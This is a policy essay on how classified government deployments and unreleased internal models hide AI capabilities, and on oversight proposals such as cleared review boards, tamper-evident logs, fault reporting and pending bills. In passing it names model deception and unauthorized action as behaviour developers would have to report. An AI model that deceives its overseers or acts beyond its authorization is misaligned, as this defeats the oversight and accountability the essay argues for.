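A model's performance on a test depends partly on the help it gets. A model that fails to break into a computer when given a single instruction may succeed with better software tools, more attempts and a few worked examples from an expert. The NSA has experts and tools that outside testers lack, and it probably knows of software flaws that nobody has published. Its classified benchmarks could therefore show that the same commercial model is better at hacking than public tests suggest.

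Removing a model's refusals can have a similar effect. If Fable 5's filters keep routing exploit-writing requests to another model, outside testers can't measure how well Fable 5 would write an exploit.

Fine-tuning on secret data could also improve a model, but probably in a fairly narrow way. Thousands of intercepted phone calls might teach it a dialect that barely appears on the internet. They are unlikely to make it much better at mathematics or at designing the next AI model.

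The government hasn't published its benchmark results, so the size of any hidden advantage is unknown. An advantage with a released model may not last long, because a very large number of people use the model, including skilled hackers trying to find out what it can do. An advantage with a restricted model could last longer. Either would most affect the people who defend hospitals, banks and other likely targets, since they would be preparing for a weaker attacker than the one the NSA had measured.

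### Models that only company staff can use

The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, published in July 2026, argues that the government itself does not know how capable AI has become. The institute says the world's best models are those that developers have just finished training, which only the developers' own staff know about and can use. It estimates that in early 2026 these models were about two months ahead of the best public ones.

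Much of the delay before a release has ordinary causes. Staff spend weeks training the model to refuse harmful requests and building systems that make it cheaper to run. Meanwhile, they use it in their own work, including research on the next model.

The institute sees a loophole in the June executive order, because it isn't clear whether officials can test models still under development, or at what stage. A company that never releases anything could stay outside the framework. The institute cites Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, which has yet to release a model.

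The June export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had a similar gap, because they reportedly named only those two models. Some reports said that a successor, which the controls didn't cover, had finished training late that month. For a few weeks, the government had therefore reduced the capability of the best publicly available AI without restricting the most capable model.

The institute wants officials to get access to a model as soon as it equals or beats its developer's previous best on the classified benchmarks. As a weaker option, it suggests regular reports on what each company's unreleased models can do and how much computing power they use.

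One of its examples doesn't fit the argument very well. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later, so the public knew the model existed before it could use it. The institute also has a political interest, as it supported the administration against Anthropic in court and favors broader government access. But disclosures from Anthropic support the main point.

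Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers an unreleased system called Model 2. The company has no plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). As Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic calls Model 2 "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", and it is only 1.5 points ahead on the company's general capability index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic didn't bother to give an internal research tool a full set of general skills.

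On these figures, the hidden model's lead depends on the type of work. It looks small for general work and considerably larger for AI research, which could widen the lead further.

Anthropic gave METR much more access. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for 11 weeks from August to October and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

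Readers have to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable commercial concern, and arguably a safety concern too, but the redactions are unrelated to classified networks.

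A separate dispute shows that redactions can affect conclusions as well as details. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version and said the true figure might exceed two. METR used numbers from that version to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

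Companies conceal more about the models' general ability than the government does, because they have each model first and decide when to mention it. Government secrecy mostly hides how the models perform in an agency's own work. The two can add up when developers give cyber defenders and agencies priority, because the public may then wait longer for a model that the developer's staff already use.

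### What can outsiders infer?

The best published benchmark score sets a minimum for the true frontier of AI capability, but public results can mislead about the speed of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see steady progress with a single jump at Mythos. With the internal models included, the same chart shows a sustained acceleration.

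The estimate is still shaky. METR's central figure from the index is 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including every developer's models lowers the central figure to 1.4.

Developers' statements about their own productivity are another clue. Anthropic says its staff wrote eight times as much production code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as they did on average before 2025. Kwa, a METR researcher, has used this kind of figure to estimate how much faster Anthropic's research is going, while noting that colleagues disagree with the assumptions. They may disagree because the estimate depends on how researchers spend their time and how useful the extra code is. If coding took half of a researcher's eight-hour day and AI made only that part eight times faster, the same work would take four and a half hours, so research would go about 1.8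 times as fast. The true figure is lower if much of the extra code is of little use, and higher if AI also helps with the other half of the day.

Financial figures are more reliable but bear less directly on the question. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Some of this apparent acceleration arises because Anthropic, which has been growing faster than OpenAI, makes up an increasing share of the total. Revenue also comes only from models that customers can use. A model like Model 2 earns nothing directly, so its developer's accounts would show at most the cost of the computers it runs on.

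Computing capacity puts a rough upper limit on a model's capability, because a company can't carry out a training run larger than its hardware allows. Outsiders can estimate that capacity by counting chips and watching data centers go up, but they can't see how much of the hardware went into one model or whether researchers have found a way to get more from the same chips. METR looked at Anthropic's data on the computing power used in training, which satellite photographs don't show.

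None of these methods would detect a modest fine-tune for an intelligence agency. They are much better at ruling out a secret government program that is years ahead.

### What if the gap were three months, or a year?

Before the recent acceleration, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on the company's index. A three-month gap equals about 4 points at that rate and about 7 points at 1.9 times that rate. Seven points is nearly as much as the roughly 8-point jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, so a three-month gap today could conceal another advance of about the size that alarmed the government in April. At the faster rate, a one-year gap would equal about 28 points, or between three and four such jumps.

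A gap between the best hidden model and the best public one does little harm to forecasts if it stays the same length. If the hidden model is always three months ahead, a forecaster who uses public data will get the speed of progress right and only has to make each date three months earlier. A growing gap is a bigger problem. If it widened from one month to four over a year, the public would see only nine months' worth of progress in those 12 months, and forecasters could conclude that AI was slowing down when it wasn't.

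A three-month gap is awkward for policy but manageable. Rules that apply at release would still take effect fairly soon after the model exists. The government's 30-day testing window would cover only the last third of the gap, so officials would have less time to prepare than the company had. Public tests would remain a reasonable guide to the general level of AI, although cyber defenders would want to assume that somebody already had a more capable model.

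A gap of a year would be far more serious. Legislators would be writing rules for models several generations old, and testing tied to a model's release would begin long after staff had started using it. A foreign spy who stole the hidden model would also have better hacking tools than the people defending American networks, a danger the America First Policy Institute raises even for shorter gaps.

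Competition makes a gap that long unlikely at present. A developer that held back its best model for a year would lose a lot of revenue, and a rival would probably release something comparable in the meantime. This holds only while selling a model is worth more to its developer than keeping it. Model 2 is a small sign that this can change, since Anthropic chose to use it for research instead of selling it.

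## What could close the gaps without revealing secrets?

Classification often hides more than necessary. A targeting brief has to stay secret, but the number of briefs a model helped write last year usually doesn't, and neither does the fact that someone tested the model first. De Mooy makes a similar distinction for the government's reviews of commercial models, and agencies could apply it to models already on classified networks. They would still need qualified people to examine the secret material and a reliable way to release the rest.

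### Experts with clearances and a duty to publish

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988, after serious safety problems came to light at the plants that made American nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy owned the plants and also judged whether they were safe. The board has five seats and roughly 100 staff, many of them engineers with clearances, and costs around $40 million a year. It keeps inspectors at the main sites. When it finds a danger, it sends the energy secretary a public recommendation. The secretary can reject it but has to answer publicly.

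In 1994 the board warned that plutonium left over from weapons production was stored unsafely, and proposed a timetable for dealing with it. The department agreed, but by 2000 it had fallen so far behind that the board issued a second recommendation. The board had put the danger on the public record and got work started, but it couldn't make the department meet its deadlines. In 2018 the department restricted the board's access to sites and staff, and Congress changed the law the next year to protect that access. By 2025 the board, like the civil liberties board, had too few members for a quorum.

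A similar board for AI could provide the testing that is now missing, by people independent of both the developer and the agency using the model. Its staff could test the installed version on real documents and publish a finding such as "this command has never tested its AI agents" without describing a mission. As with the weapons plants, the agency is judging the safety of something it badly wants to use, and outsiders can understand many of the safety problems without knowing the secrets.

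The comparison is weaker on speed and standards. A plutonium building lasts for decades, but a model may be in service for only a few months. If each review took a year, the board would mostly report on models that agencies had already replaced. Engineers also broadly agree on how much radiation is too much, whereas nobody has set an acceptable error rate for summaries of intelligence reports.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using research centers that already have cleared staff, which would be quicker than creating a board. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of OpenAI's proposals for federal law, Khan (2026) warns that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to bring classified expertise into model testing don't yet exist in usable form. Khan also suggests that a government evaluator could be faster and more independent than a new industry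 of private ones, since there are only about five frontier developers to assess. That seems especially likely on classified networks, provided the evaluator doesn't work for the agency using the model.

A cheaper option is to bring in an outsider only for difficult decisions. The US surveillance court, which approves national security wiretaps in secret, heard almost entirely from the government for most of its history. Since 2015 it has had a panel of cleared outside advisers, mostly lawyers, who can argue in cases that raise new or significant questions. In 2018 they argued that the FBI wasn't keeping proper records of its searches for Americans in Section 702 data. The court largely agreed, an appeals court upheld the record-keeping requirement, and the FBI changed its procedures.

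An agency could similarly ask a cleared AI specialist to argue against an authorization to operate before the authorizing official signs it. A few advisers would cost very little. But that official usually works for the organization that wants the model, unlike the surveillance court's independent judge. The specialist would also have to run the model to do more than criticize other people's tests, whereas a lawyer can learn a lot about a statute by reading it.

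### Reviewers who can say no

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner has more leverage than the American nuclear board because intelligence agencies need the office's approval for their most intrusive warrants. In 2019 the commissioner found that MI5 had kept intercepted data without the safeguards the law required, and the office scrutinized MI5's warrant applications more closely until MI5 made changes. A tribunal later found that the failings went back to late 2014, which means inspectors had missed them for years despite having access to secret systems.

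The Dutch review committee for the intelligence services (CTIVD) can also issue binding decisions on complaints. In 2022, after a complaint from the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, it ordered the civilian and military services to destroy five bulk datasets they had kept too long.

These bodies would be good templates for overseeing AI in surveillance, where a reviewer can check what an agency did against a warrant or a legal limit on keeping data. They would be much less useful for overseeing reliability, because reviewers would have no such limit to check against and no agency needs an outsider's permission to install a model. Giving a reviewer power over military uses would also raise the Pentagon's complaint against Anthropic, that someone outside the chain of command could block an operation.

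### Logs that nobody can quietly change

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would let the Pentagon approve AI for "high-consequence" work only if logs and record retention were good enough to support an investigation. Such work includes recommending targets, so the bill would cover language models that the autonomous weapons directive probably doesn't. It wouldn't require that the logs be tamper-evident or that an inspector general get a copy.

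In a tamper-evident log, software calculates a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone later alters or removes an entry, the fingerprints from that point on no longer match. An inspector general could receive only the latest fingerprint each day and leave the conversations on the agency's network until investigators needed them. The fingerprint would show whether anyone had changed the log since that day, but not whether the log was complete in the first place.

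Storing the logs would be cheap. If a department sent 100,000 queries a day with 100 kilobytes of text each, a year's log would be less than 4 terabytes and fit on one hard drive. Agents would produce far larger logs. Keeping retired models' weights for investigators would also require the developer's agreement.

Protecting the log is harder, because it would be very useful to a spy. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had stolen the background-check records of 21.5 million people, which it had collected partly to decide who should get security clearances. Sending the inspector general only fingerprints avoids creating a second copy of the log, but the original is still a target. Deleting entries sooner would reduce the damage from a theft, but if the agency deleted everything after a year, an inspector general's evaluation that took 22 months could lose evidence before it was finished.

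### Telling the developer what went wrong

Gillibrand's bill would require developers to report stolen weights or poisoned training data to the Pentagon within 72 hours, and newly discovered behavior such as deception or unauthorized action within seven days. These reports would be useful even if a developer couldn't see the classified network, because a fault it found in a public model might also affect the government's copy. But the bill wouldn't require the Pentagon to tell the developer about faults that Pentagon users found.

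The government already does something similar with software. When an American agency finds an unknown security flaw in a commercial product, officials decide whether to tell the vendor or keep it secret for spying. In January 2020, Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates after the NSA reported it. Microsoft learned what was wrong with its code without having to learn anything about the NSA's operations. The director of national intelligence reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws through this process in 2023.

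A model's errors are harder to clean of secrets because they depend on the documents it was reading. In the hypothetical case of the militia building, a cleared specialist could invent 40 notes about a warehouse, including one saying that a tenant had left in May. If the model again wrote that the tenant had been there since May, the agency could send the invented notes to the developer. The specialist would need about 600 runs for a 95 percent chance of reproducing a fault that appears once in 200. If the fault depended on a secret report format, it might disappear when the specialist rewrote the example, so the developer would need an engineer with a clearance.

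The main cost would be staff. If users flagged one in every 1,000 of those 100,000 daily queries, the agency would get 100 reports a day. At half an hour each, sorting them would take about six people working full time, not counting the time needed to rewrite examples.

The most serious objection to sharing fault reports with developers is that anyone who stole the reports could learn how to fool the government's model. Agencies could mix in reports from unclassified services such as GenAI.mil to hide which faults came from secret work, but a thief could still exploit the faults. However, sharing the reports would give the developer a chance to fix the faults, and an adversary might find some of them anyway by testing the public model.

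An agency could set up this channel without a new law. Pistillo and Stix want agencies to write behavioral tests into prototype contracts, and the same contracts could specify how to return sanitized fault reports.

### What the public could see

Intelligence agencies already publish counts of some secret activities. The director of national intelligence's transparency reports show that FBI searches for Americans in Section 702 data fell from about 119,000 in the 2022 reporting year to about 57,000 the next year. The reports don't name the people the FBI searched for. The Pentagon could similarly publish how many queries its classified models answered, how many serious errors users reported and how many testing requirements officials waived.

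A count needs clear definitions to be useful. The FBI's 2022 figure, for example, was about 204,000 under an older counting method. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, a reportable incident still had no settled definition. Error counts could also make a careful agency look worse than one where nobody reports mistakes. Frequently published figures might reveal that an operation was coming, since planners would probably use the model more beforehand, but rounded yearly totals would mostly avoid that.

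De Mooy's proposal for reviews of commercial models includes consequences for agencies that don't report. A missed report would trigger a notice to an inspector general or Congress, and if the lapses continued, Congress would have to approve the program again. The government would also publicly log any waiver of the reporting duty.

Unclassified summaries would help explain the numbers. CTIVD publishes its findings and puts the secrets in a classified annex. American inspectors general publish summaries inconsistently, as the Maven evaluation showed. A summary might take a few days to write and clear. It could mislead readers, because they can't check it against the secret report. For that reason, the reviewer should write it rather than the agency under review.

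The public also lacks safety results for government versions. A developer could name the public model it started from and publish both versions' results on the same tests, much as Anthropic published results for both Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. A foreign government might learn too much about what American agencies have from results on hacking or weapons, but publishing how often a government version invents sources seems less dangerous.

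Some information becomes less sensitive with time. US rules generally declassify historically valuable records automatically after 25 years, with exceptions, but that is far too late to help anyone choose or regulate a model. The surveillance court's October 2018 ruling on FBI searches became public, with redactions, about a year later. An agency could aim to publish a model's failures within a similar period after retiring it. Newer models may share the old one's weaknesses, so the agency would first have to rerun the failed tests on its current model and keep secret any failures that recurred. That would take skilled staff away from testing new models.

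### Do the pending bills cover classified networks?

| Bill | Who would have duties | Does it cover classified deployments? | What would the public get? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Developers | Partly | Redacted safety reports |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers | Partly | Redacted reports, possibly delayed indefinitely |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Pentagon and its AI contractors | Yes | No required reports |

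The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would make developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue hire licensed auditors twice a year. It would also authorize $100 million a year for three years for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center would need a developer's consent to publish information the developer had given it. The audit and transparency rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

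The draft doesn't exempt national security systems, but the audits and safety reports center on "catastrophic risk", which the draft defines to exclude risks from lawful federal activity. A developer could therefore report on the danger of a terrorist misusing its model without covering the army's lawful use of it.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. In July the draft's sponsors introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of the same framework, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The act was still in committee in the U.S. House in September.

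The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, keeps the exclusion for lawful federal activity but also covers confidential deployments. A developer that deployed a model under national security secrecy could delay publishing its safety report if it sent the report to the Commerce Department by the time of deployment. It could wait to publish until it deployed the model without such secrecy, which might never happen with a version built for intelligence agencies. Still, an official outside the agency using the model would have the report. Developers would also have to send Commerce unredacted copies of the safety reports they publish. Khan recommends a similar arrangement so that a regulator can check what a company has left out.

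The bill would require only the largest developers to use licensed verifiers, who would report at least every six months. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, likes that the bill would license competing organizations without writing one testing method into law. The bill would give verifiers access to a developer's records and systems, but not to an agency's network. If Anthropic can't see what Claude does at the Pentagon, its verifier couldn't either. Verifiers would have to describe any important limits on their access, so readers might at least learn that the verifiers hadn't examined the classified work.

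The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from enforcing many of their own rules on frontier developers. Khan warns that overriding state law before federal rules are working could leave a period with neither in force. The bill creates that risk because it sets no delay for overriding state law but gives developers a year to publish their safety frameworks.

Gillibrand's bill is the best fit for military networks because it regulates the Pentagon's use of AI directly and has no exemption for classified systems. It would cover the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, but not the CIA. Each high-consequence application would need realistic testing and a legal review, then approval from an official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Pentagon would have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before it first deployed a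 new category of high-consequence AI. The notice would summarize the tests and identify the people accountable for decisions. But replacing one model with another in an existing category might not require a new notice. The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee in June.

### The case against more oversight

Every additional person with access to a secret could leak it. Edward Snowden, whose 2013 leaks exposed the NSA's surveillance programs, was a contractor with a clearance. Roughly 4 million people hold US clearances, so a few dozen evaluators would barely change the total. But a leak by an evaluator would be unusually dangerous, because evaluators would have to see the work of all 13 units to notice the same fault in each. Agencies divide secrets into separate programs to prevent anyone from seeing that much. Agencies could lower the risk by giving evaluators only sanitized examples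 at first, and the originals when they had a specific reason to see them, though this would make some patterns harder to spot.

Reporting and approval can also slow operations. A headquarters choosing hundreds of targets a day can't wait for an under secretary to approve each new use of a model. Gillibrand's bill partly allows for this by letting the Pentagon notify Congress up to 48 hours after a deployment in extraordinary circumstances, but it has no similar exception for approval. Logs, yearly counts and delayed declassification would hardly slow anyone down. Fault reports would take users' time, but users could file them after finishing urgent work.

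Defenders of the current system also argue that elected officials already answer for military decisions. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off funding, but nobody elects a safety board. If a board publicly warned against a model and a commander used it anyway, the commander might be blamed for a death the model had nothing to do with. Some commanders would respond by avoiding useful tools. This is a good reason to limit an AI board to recommendations, as Congress did with the nuclear board, and to leave the decision to use force with the officials who answer for it. But those officials can't weigh a model's error rate unless someone has measured it and told them.
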